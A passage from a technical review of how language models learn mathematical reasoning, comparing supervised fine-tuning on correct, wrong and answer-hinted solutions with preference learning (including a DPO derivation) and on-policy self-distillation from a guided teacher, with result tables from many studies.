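Hong and colleagues found the same rise in a much smaller model, OPT-350M. They fine-tuned it on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogue responses that people had compared in pairs. The rejected responses became more likely along with the preferred ones, and sometimes ended up more likely than them. People liked the rejected responses less, but those responses need not contain faulty reasoning, so this experiment is better evidence about style than about mistakes.

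Both studies tracked responses to the model's training prompts, where SFT is most likely to separate good responses from bad ones. Neither used hinted text, so the effect does not depend on hidden guidance.

### Training on wrong solutions

In the fork example, if the student trained on the wrong solution instead and the probability of the right branch moved to 0.4, the right solution would still become 88 times more likely. Wrong solutions should therefore be useful training text, and several experiments have found that they are.

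Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then damaged the solutions in various ways and repeated the fine-tuning. The figures are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
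| Solutions with a wrong final answer | 63.1% |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Differences of a few points mean little here. Two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems, and removing 20% of the "wait" sentences gave a lower score than removing all of them. The difference in score between damaging the contents of the reasoning and damaging its order is much larger.

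Averaging explains the result for digits. If 70% of digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong one 7% of the time. A student that learns these frequencies still gives the correct digit the highest probability. Once all digits are random, each appears 10% of the time and the student can't learn which is correct. But plausible errors are not random. A writer who tends to confuse 12 with 24 will make the same mistake in many solutions, so averaging will not remove it.

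The solutions with wrong answers are a better test, because a model made those mistakes by itself. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, with teachers smaller than their students. Each teacher had learned reasoning through reinforcement learning and wrote one solution per problem. The figures are averages over five tests.

| Student | Teacher | Before training | Wrong solutions only | Correct solutions only | All solutions |
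|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.7% | 43.8% | 50.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 38.9% | 55.9% | 59.8% | 58.7% |

Wrong solutions produced 65% to 83% of the improvement that correct ones did. In the experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues, the share was 67%. Yuan and colleagues describe one case where the teacher's solution had a sound structure but a numerical error. The student kept the structure and got the calculation right.

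The comparison is imperfect because each problem has only one solution, so the correct and wrong sets cover different problems, and the wrong set probably contains the harder ones. Some of the gain may also come from learning to state an answer in the expected format. Even so, all three students did better with correct solutions, by 3 to 7 points, so the content of the solutions has some effect.

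A model can also learn to copy the form of another model's output without benefiting from it. Some models answer arithmetic questions more accurately after writing a fixed sequence of irrelevant tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on such sequences from Claude Opus 4.5. Qwen learned to reproduce the sequences, but they did not themselves improve its accuracy, because whatever computation had made them useful to Claude was not in the text.

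### A lower loss and a worse student

If most of the loss comes from wording that right and wrong solutions share, a low loss need not mean a good student. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, on the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems. They kept only solutions with correct answers. The training loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions but levelled off at about 0.6 on the others. All four students nevertheless scored lower after training on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions:

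| Student | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 | Trained on gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Longer training did not close the gap in the two students tested, and raising the limit on response length did not close it in the three students that supported a higher limit.

The difference in loss came mainly from easy tokens, which were more common in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and lowered their average. After Qwen3-8B had trained on these solutions, about 75% of their tokens had a loss below 0.1. The tokens that remained hard were mostly words that direct the reasoning, such as "perhaps" and "another" in one set and "thus" and "yields" in the other. On a sample of these words, the average loss was similar for both teachers, at 1.53 and 1.78.

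The students also copied their teacher's habits. Steps that introduced a new idea made up 33.3% of the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and 22.5% of the others, and DeepSeek-R1 more often moved from one new idea to another without working out the first. Qwen3-8B did the same after training on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions. To test whether this habit caused the lower scores, the researchers retrained Qwen3-8B on the half of those solutions with the lowest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Average accuracy rose from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the half with the highest share lowered it to 56.2%. Accuracy also fell when they removed the longest solutions instead, so length does not explain the gain.

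This result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that students do worse when guided text lacks doubt, because a student can evidently copy too much hesitation as well as too little. The guided solutions in that study had lost nearly all of their doubt words, whereas the filter here removed only the solutions that branched most.

Imitation can raise accuracy on easier problems while lowering it on harder ones. In *RASFT*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 10,000 worked solutions. Its accuracy rose from 32.4% to 51.5% on MATH-500 but fell from 7.3% to 1.9% on AIME 2024 (from 35 correct attempts in 480 to 9). They attribute such results to training that fits the surface of one solution and suppresses the model's own ways of reasoning.

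One alternative they tested supports this explanation. It scales each token's loss by the student's probability for that token, so very unlikely tokens have almost no effect on training. Average accuracy over six tests was 32.1% with this method, compared with 19.4% for plain SFT. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from training the student towards tokens it would hardly ever write. These include the tokens in hinted solutions for which the writer relied on the answer.

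### How far form can take a capable model

The results for wrong solutions suggest a more favourable view of imitation. A capable model may already be able to do the mathematics and learn mainly the form of long, careful reasoning from the training text. If so, it would matter little that SFT does not identify mistakes.

Several findings support this view. Li, Cao and colleagues needed only 17,000 solutions to raise Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, and a method that changes fewer than 5% of the model's parameters worked about as well as full fine-tuning. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) tracked how the interactions between inputs that models rely on changed during SFT. At first, the models mostly dropped noisy interactions that cancelled one another out, and rarely learned reliable new ones. This stage was very short, and further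 training mainly added patterns that fitted only the training data.

The view applies less well to weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B scored below 10% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, even when Li, Cao and colleagues picked the best of eight attempts, and fine-tuning on correct solutions helped it only marginally. In general, their fine-tuned students did about as well in one attempt as the models without fine-tuning did with the best of 2 to 16. SFT on this scale seems to make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Training on far more data may do more than that, since the same Llama model reached 94.8% on MATH-500 after training on the gpt-oss-120b solutions.

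Form also has to mean more than wording, because the student needed text in which each step followed from earlier ones. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the reasoning steps from the training text, the student used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.5%. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of the student's responses opened with a word such as "alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

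Hinted text can break this connection, as it does where the 8 appears in the counting problem. The importance of form therefore does not count in favour of hinted solutions, and it may help explain why they did so much damage to the models that Lee and colleagues tested, which could already reason at length.

A student model that does its own mathematics will make its own mistakes, even when its text is well formed. Zhu, Xia and colleagues tested whether a model needs to learn from its mistakes. They trained one copy of a model only to raise the probability of its correct solutions and another only to lower the probability of its wrong ones. Lowering a wrong token's probability raises those of the other tokens in proportion to their existing values, so the second method relies on what the model has already learned.

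Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to make correct solutions more likely improved its accuracy in a single attempt. But with more than eight attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than before training. Making wrong solutions less likely gave similar accuracy in a single attempt and kept the benefit of repeated attempts up to 256, the largest number tested.

The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode switched off. The model scored 94.5% on the MATH test with the mode on, so it had the ability. With the mode off, raising the probability of its correct solutions made its MATH results worse, while lowering the probability of its wrong ones brought it to 94.0%. This shows that a model can already have the knowledge it needs and still gain more from being steered away from its errors than from repeating its successes. It does not fully refute the favourable view of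 imitation, because the correct solutions came from the model's short mode and may have reinforced the wrong form.

Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *SVSR* about training text written with the answer available. For a model that reasons about images, they had GPT-4o check and revise its reasoning until it reached the known answer. They expected SFT on these texts to teach the format of checking and correcting, but not a strong preference for sound reasoning over reasoning that only looks plausible, so they followed SFT with preference learning on the model's own attempts.

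## Preference learning on what the model will see at test time

Preference learning trains on two responses to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. Unlike SFT, it can therefore show the student a tempting mistake and mark it as a mistake. A developer can also use a hidden answer to pick the better response without the answer affecting how either response is written.

### Building the pairs

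The procedure has four steps:

1. The student attempts each problem several times, with only the observable context in its prompt.
2. The developer checks the final answers against the hidden label and sorts the attempts into right and wrong.
3. The developer pairs a right attempt with a wrong one, preferably one that reads well and fails at a particular step.
4. Training makes the right attempt more likely relative to the wrong one, with the same observable context as the prompt for both.

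For the counting problem, the preferred solution could be one that uses the multiples of 12 and reaches 33, and the rejected solution one that uses the multiples of 24 and reaches 37. The student wrote both without seeing the correct answer, 33, so it can produce the preferred solution unaided.

The method needs problems that the student sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If the student succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $K$ attempts include both a success and a failure is $1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$. With five attempts, this is 94% for $p = 0.5$ and 41% for $p = 0.1$, but only 0.5% for $p = 0.001$. The hardest problems therefore drop out, as they do with blind sampling and filtering. More attempts recover some of them, but Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* that this produced worse students. They suspect that the model almost always solved or almost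 always failed the added problems.

A right answer can come from bad reasoning, so lucky guesses can end up as preferred examples. *Sequent-Prover* adds a stricter check for tasks that a model solves by writing small programs for a logic solver. An attempt counts as preferred only if its answer is right and at least one of its programs ran, was not trivial and reflected the problem. Attempts with a right answer but weak programs can be used as rejected examples. A teacher model writes the attempts instead of the student, but it too sees only the problem.

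### Deriving the loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a standard goal in reinforcement learning. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The new model $\pi$ should earn a high reward without moving far from the copy:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

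The number $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

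Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible text. Comparisons remove it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices, gives the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-probability of the observed preference gives the DPO loss:

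$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The two $Z$ terms cancel only if both responses have the same prompt. If one prompt contained a hint and the other did not, the terms would differ and the derivation would fail.

### What the loss changes

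In the earlier example of two solutions that share ten tokens, SFT left the student with a probability of 0.8 for each shared token and a fork of 0.6 for the right branch against 0.4 for the wrong one. Take that student as the reference, and suppose DPO moves the fork to 0.8 and 0.2. The shared tokens add the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel, which leaves

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.6} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.4} = 0.288 + 0.693 = 0.981.$$

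The odds of taking the right branch have risen from 1.5:1 to 4:1, and 0.981 is the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin inside $\sigma$ is 0.098, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.645. All of this fall comes from the fork, whereas under SFT about 96% of the fall in loss came from the shared tokens.

DPO also changes the logits differently from SFT. Suppose the student has written "the multiples of", and the right solution continues with "12" and the wrong one with "24". DPO subtracts the SFT gradient for "24" from the one for "12", which leaves a push of +1 on "12", −1 on "24" and 0 on every other token, all multiplied by a common factor. The table sets that factor to 1 and compares one DPO step with the earlier SFT step.

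| Next token | Before | SFT push | After SFT | DPO push | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.66 | +1 | 0.78 |
| "24", a mistake | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.13 | −1 | 0.04 |
| "both", a harmless rewording | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.12 |
| All other tokens | 0.10 | −0.10 in total | 0.08 | 0 | 0.06 |

Unlike SFT, DPO distinguishes the mistake from the rewording, but only because the rejected solution contains the mistake this student tends to make. If the rejected solution had continued with "57", the push on "24" would have been zero.

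DPO is less precise after the two solutions diverge. It pushes down the probability of every later token in the wrong solution, including correct arithmetic that follows from the mistake.

### Who writes the preferred response

A developer could also use a solution written with the hint as the preferred response and the student's failed attempt as the rejected one. This brings back the train-inference gap, even though neither prompt contains the hint.

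To see why, let $p_w(y \mid x)$ and $p_l(y \mid x)$ be the distributions from which the developer independently draws preferred and rejected responses. With unlimited pairs and a fully flexible model, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The ratio depends only on whether an attempt is right if both sides come from the student's blind attempts. But if a guided writer supplies the preferred side, the ratio is high for any text that resembles guided writing, even if it is wrong. On the counting problem, the student could then move towards "The answer is 37, so this sum counts 4 numbers twice". The exponent makes this worse, because at $\beta = 0.1$ a text twice as common on the preferred side as on the rejected side has its probability multiplied by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ before rescaling.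 Real training stops far short of this solution but moves in the same direction.

How much harm guided text does depends on how openly the writer uses the guidance. Choudhury and Sodhi varied this in their household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based game, with GPT-4o as the guided teacher and Llama3-8B as the student. They wrote five versions of the teacher's prompt, ranging from no use of the hidden state to free use, and ran one round of training with each. The student's success rate before this training was 65.7%.

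| Teacher's use of the hidden state | Student's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.1% |
| Moderate (the middle of five levels) | 91.0% |
| Unrestricted | 5.2% |

In one task, the agent has to put two kettles in a cabinet. The unrestricted teacher told it to go straight to stove burner 4 because the kettle was there. The moderate teacher chose the same burner but gave a reason the student could have thought of, that kettles are more likely to be on burners or countertops than in drawers. The burner number is still a leak, but the habit of searching likely places first transfers to other tasks. The unrestricted corrections didn't teach this habit, and the student trained on them ended up far worse than before.

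Those students trained with SFT, so the experiment shows the effect of the text, not of the preference loss. Choudhury and Sodhi also tried DPO, with the teacher's correction as the preferred response and the student's own step as the rejected one. After one round the student's success rate was 71.6%, compared with 91.0% for SFT on the same kind of corrections. KTO, a related method, reached 88.1% with settings that ignored the rejected steps, which makes it behave much like SFT. Choudhury and Sodhi suggest that SFT makes more aggressive use of the corrections. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o and Llama write differently, so DPO could lower its loss by learning style instead of better ways to search.

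A stronger teacher was not essential in this game. When Llama3-8B acted as its own guided teacher, SFT raised its success rate from 65.7% to 82.1% after one round and 91.8% after two, matching the best result with GPT-4o as the teacher. The student also improved by teaching itself in an online shopping task, but it did not outperform an unaided GPT-4o.

### Does it beat imitation?

In early experiments, Pang and colleagues found that a loss using both right and wrong solutions clearly beat SFT on the right ones alone, and *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data* (Setlur et al., 2024) reported an eightfold gain in efficiency from using wrong model-written solutions to train mathematical reasoning. Its method is one of several that compare single steps instead of whole solutions.

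A rejected response can be useful even if it isn't a mistake the student would make. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) took the human-written solutions to GSM8K's training problems and made a rejected version of each step by replacing its digits at random, which doesn't produce plausible errors. Falcon2-11B scored 54.7% on the test before training, 55.4% after SFT on the solutions, and 58.9% after a further stage of DPO. On AQuA, a harder set of algebra questions, SFT lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 30.7% and DPO then raised it to 35.0%. However, the extra stage of training may account for some of the DPO model's gain.

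Xu and colleagues compared preference learning with SFT more closely. Their method, RISE, pairs a right attempt by the student with a wrong one. It also has the student damage single steps of the right attempt by changing a number, swapping two terms or deleting one, and pairs each damaged step with the original. Only about ten tokens change in each step, so almost everything else cancels in the loss. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on both kinds of pairs and trained another copy with SFT on the same preferred solutions.

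| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH | Logic puzzles (cells correct) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.4% | 52.2% | 21.5% | 43.9% |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 87.8% | 59.1% | 12.5% | 31.1% |
| RISE | 88.4% | 59.9% | 23.2% | 47.5% |

In mathematics, the field of the training data, preference learning improved on SFT by less than one point. DPO on whole attempts, without the damaged steps, reached 58.2% on MATH, slightly below SFT. The differences were large outside mathematics, where SFT did serious harm and RISE did none. This might be because a loss that cancels shared wording is less likely to change how the model writes in general, though the amount of damage also depends on settings such as the learning rate.

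Training on the damaged steps reduced some of the errors it was meant to prevent. About 75% of Qwen2-7B's errors on MATH were slips within a step, such as miscalculations, wrong substitutions and missing terms. After RISE, the model made fewer wrong substitutions and dropped fewer terms, whereas ordinary DPO reduced neither. The model misunderstood problems more often after either method. RISE also didn't help with the hardest problems. A 72-billion-parameter model solved 4 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 both before and after RISE.

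*Sequent-Prover* gives the fairest test of whether DPO justifies its compute. Its 4-billion-parameter student first trained with SFT on accepted attempts. One copy then trained with DPO and another with more SFT, using equal compute. The figures come from five difficult benchmarks, with four attempts per problem.

| Training | Average accuracy | All four attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 40.9% |
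| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 43.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 44.0% |

More imitation made the student as consistent as DPO did, with average accuracy only 1.2 points lower. Across all 37 benchmarks, SFT raised the student's accuracy from 85.6% to 96.0%, and DPO then raised it to 97.0%. In *Sequent-Prover*, DPO was more useful for the largest student, which has 27 billion parameters. SFT lowered that model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.9%, and DPO then raised it to 99.5%. However, these preference pairs came from the teacher, so they contain the teacher's mistakes, which may differ from the student's.

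Qian and colleagues drew preference pairs from the student during training. After SFT on reasoning that GPT-4o had revised, the student regularly wrote new attempts, and a teacher model picked a better and a worse one based on correctness, coherence and the quality of the checking. The researchers measured how the student handled its own mistakes at each stage.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Average accuracy, six tests | Own errors it detected | Wrong answers it corrected | Right answers it spoiled |
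|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.9% | 48.2% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| After SFT | 59.8% | 61.9% | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| After preference learning | 62.5% | 69.2% | 23.1% | 2.9% |

SFT on the guided text taught the student to revise its answers more often, including answers that were already right. Preference learning then increased useful revisions and cut harmful ones by nearly half. This is consistent with SFT teaching the form of checking and preference comparisons teaching when to change an answer. But the second stage also used about four times as many examples, some from other datasets, and no control model received more SFT instead. Some of the early preference pairs also came from the guided SFT data.

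### A preferred response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the probabilities of the right and wrong branches at the fork move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.05, with the remaining 0.65 going to other tokens. The odds between the two branches are now 6:1. The loss is 0.626, lower than at 0.8 and 0.2, even though the student takes the right branch half as often as before.

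This would come from the text outside the fork, because at the fork itself training directly raises the probability of the right token. When two solutions are nearly identical, lowering the probability of the wording in one also lowers the probability of similar wording in the other, since the same weights produce both. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) lists falling probabilities of preferred responses among the commonly observed problems of preference learning.

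Xu and colleagues guard against it by adding an SFT term for the preferred solution, which applies only when the model gives that solution a lower probability than the reference model does. In their experiment, the term raised accuracy on MATH from 59.4% to 59.9%, so it helped slightly but was not essential.

### Learning the wrong difference

A model can lower the loss by learning any regular difference between the right and wrong attempts. If the right attempt is the shorter one in 70% of pairs, a model that has learned only to favour shorter texts, and no mathematics, can bring the average loss down to 0.611. That is lower than the 0.645 from moving the fork to 0.8 and 0.2.

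Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, ran into this problem when they built preference pairs for code completion, where the model must fill a gap given the code before and after it. The preferred response is the code a developer wrote there. For the rejected response, they asked a stronger model to write an alternative that uses a method, argument, variable or import that does not exist. An early prompt produced names beginning with "Fake" or "Bogus". A student can learn to avoid such words without learning which methods exist, so the researchers changed the prompt to ask for plausible names.

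DPO failed badly even with better pairs. The researchers trained models on 100,000 pairs and counted how often the models reproduced the developer's code exactly on Delulu, a test covering the same four kinds of invention in seven programming languages.

| Exact matches on Delulu | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | 42.9% |
| SFT on the developers' code | 58.7% | 61.7% |
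| DPO | 13.3% | 24.2% |
| ORPO | 59.7% | 62.4% |

Erfanian and colleagues attribute the collapse to models that keep writing past the end of the gap. This could happen because both responses stop at the same place, so their effects on the stop token largely cancel in the DPO loss, whereas SFT trains the model to stop correctly in every example. But overlong output explains only part of the failure. When the researchers cut each completion to the right number of lines, the larger DPO model still matched only 25.8% of the time.

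Training with ORPO on the same pairs did not cause a collapse. ORPO's loss is an SFT loss with an added penalty on the rejected response, so it keeps raising the probability of the preferred text. DPO's lack of an SFT term is therefore a likely cause of its collapse, although the experiment did not test DPO with one. The ranking of methods also varies between tasks, since Lahlou and colleagues found that DPO did better than ORPO and KTO in mathematics.

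### Preferences against backtracking

Preference learning can discourage useful habits such as backtracking when a judge ranks responses by overall quality. Zhao and colleagues took 50 questions from mathematics and reasoning benchmarks and chose two correct responses to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the response without backtracking in a large majority of cases, under both detailed and minimal instructions.

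When both responses answer a question correctly, this is a reasonable choice, because the backtracking only made the text longer. The harm appears across many questions. Suppose a direct strategy scores 1 on eight questions out of ten and 0 on the other two, while a careful strategy scores 0.9 on all ten. The careful strategy has the higher total, 9 against 8, but it loses eight of the ten comparisons, and a ranking doesn't record the size of each win or loss.

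Zhao and colleagues prove that this loss of information can be severe. They treat a pretrained model as a set of $m$ strategies, and training as learning which to use for which question. Any method that learns only from rankings will, for some goal, fall short of the best achievable result by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, provided there are far more possible questions than strategies. It is a worst case, and a small number of actual scores is enough to avoid it.

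Pairing by a hidden label avoids the problem in the ten-question example. The eight questions that both strategies answer correctly produce no pairs, and on the other two the careful strategy is preferred. But if wrong attempts contain more hesitation than right ones, perhaps because the student was struggling, DPO could still teach the student to avoid hesitation itself. Kim and colleagues' results with a penalty on doubt words suggest this would lower accuracy.

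### When SFT is enough

SFT works well when the student could have written the target from what it sees and mostly needs to learn a habit or a format. Code completion is close to this case because the surrounding file usually contains much of what the developer needed, and the untrained models often failed by not stopping in time. ALFWorld is similar when the teacher's corrections describe a general way to search.

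SFT also needs enough data. In the code experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.9% before training, but 18.7% after SFT on 5,000 examples and 26.9% after 20,000. It reached 61.7% with 50,000 examples and did not improve further with 100,000.

Wrong responses can still help choose what the student imitates. Erfanian and colleagues showed the invented code to three other models, without saying that it might be wrong, and sorted the examples by how many models it fooled. They then trained on 5,000 examples from each group, using only the developers' code. Accuracy was 32.7% for the group with the least convincing errors and 37.4% and 37.7% for the other two. They argue that selecting examples by difficulty is one reason SFT could match ORPO, but SFT also did well on their main training set, which did not use this filter.

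## A guided teacher that scores the student's own attempts

A preference pair marks one whole attempt as better than another, but doesn't show which tokens made it better. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) gives the student a target at every token of its own attempt. The target comes from a copy of the same model that is also given guidance, such as a reference solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced this version for mathematics.

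### One model in two roles

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student attempts a problem $x$ with only the observable context in its prompt.
2. The teacher receives the problem, the reference solution $y^*$ and a request to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. It reads the student's attempt $\hat y$ and gives its own next-token probabilities at every position.
3. A divergence $D$, such as KL, measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities at each position.
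4. Training changes the student to reduce the average gap and leaves the teacher fixed.

With $p_S$ for the student and $p_T$ for the teacher, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<n})\,\big\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\big)\right].$$

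When $D$ is the KL divergence in this order, known as forward KL, the push on each token's logit is proportional to $p_T - p_S$, as Robert and Qader derive. Suppose the student has written "the multiples of" in the counting problem, and the teacher has seen a solution that uses the multiples of 12. With invented probabilities, the pushes could be:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Push on the logit |
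|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| "24", a mistake | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.19 |
| "both", a harmless rewording | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| All other tokens | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

SFT on guided text rarely reaches the places where the student goes wrong, while OPSD trains the student there. But OPSD can separate a mistake from a rewording only as well as the teacher can. In this example, the teacher lowers the probability of the rewording "both" almost as much as that of the mistake "24", because its reference solution uses "12".

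OPSD removes exposure bias but keeps the train-inference gap. For example, if the student writes "this sum counts", a teacher given the answer, 33, can put nearly all its probability on "8", a number the student has not derived.

OPSD is appealing because it trains on far fewer generated tokens than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of attempts and rewards the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem for OPSD, and a group of attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each for GRPO. OPSD still matched or beat GRPO. For Qwen3-1.7B, it raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 43.9% within 50 steps. Robert and Qader point out that 43.9% was the best score from any point in training, and that the final score was 41.1%.

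Zhao and colleagues found that the largest gaps between teacher and student came from stylistic words rather than mathematical ones, so they capped how much each vocabulary item could add to the loss.

### Training the guided teacher as well

A frozen teacher may not know how to use its guidance. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* reports that smaller models often fail to exploit a stronger agent's recorded actions until they have trained on doing so. Its method, π-Distill, trains the guided teacher $\pi^T$ and the unguided student $\pi^S$ together, as one set of weights with two prompts. The teacher's objective is

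$$J_T = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi^T(\cdot \mid s, I)}[R(o,s)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^T(\cdot \mid s, I)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi^S(\cdot \mid s)]\big).$$

Here $s$ is the observable history, $I$ the guidance, $o$ an attempt and $R$ its reward. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the bracketed quantity as fixed. The teacher thus earns reward for success but pays for writing what the student would find unlikely. The student learns from the same attempts:

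$$J_S = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi^T(\cdot \mid s, I)}\left[\frac{\pi^S(o \mid s)}{\mathrm{sg}[\pi^T(o \mid s, I)]}R(o,s)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}[\pi^T(\cdot \mid s, I)]\,\|\,\pi^S(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The ratio is an importance weight that discounts successful attempts the student would hardly ever write without help. The full objective is $\alpha J_T + (1-\alpha)J_S$. At $\alpha = 1$, only the guided role trains, and the student can improve only because it shares the teacher's weights. At $\alpha = 0$, training uses only the student's objective.

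Unlike OPSD, π-Distill trains the student on the teacher's text, which reintroduces exposure bias. The penalty in $J_T$ limits this bias by keeping the teacher's text close to the student's own. In early experiments, training the teacher first and the student afterwards worked less well than training them together.

The main tests were retail customer service (τ-Bench retail) and trip planning under constraints (TravelPlanner). The guidance came from successful runs by DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, 15,885 for retail and 1,986 for trip planning. π-Distill beat the usual method of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even when that method used DeepSeek's full written reasoning and π-Distill had only its actions. A version of OPSD with an added reward also did so in some cases. These results held for three models from two families, and the training also helped on airline customer service and seven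 sets of search questions.

π-Distill worked best when the guidance was useful but did not move the teacher far from the student. For OPSD, the amount of information in the guidance mattered more. Both methods also rewarded the model for completing the task, so their success doesn't show that a guided teacher's scores are enough on their own.

### Thinking models get worse

Training on the teacher's scores without a reward can harm the student. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, applied OPSD to five models that write long reasoning before they answer. The teacher saw a full reference solution. The figures are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another competition, with 16 attempts per problem.

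| Model | Before OPSD | After OPSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

All five models became less accurate, and the smallest lost 17% of its original accuracy. The training attempts stopped at 4,096 tokens while the test allowed 38,912, so the models might have forgotten how to reason at length. To check this, Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B under the same limit with Qwen3-8B as its teacher. Accuracy rose to 39.2% when the larger teacher saw only the problem and fell to 35.0% when it also saw the solution. The short training attempts therefore cannot fully explain the decline.

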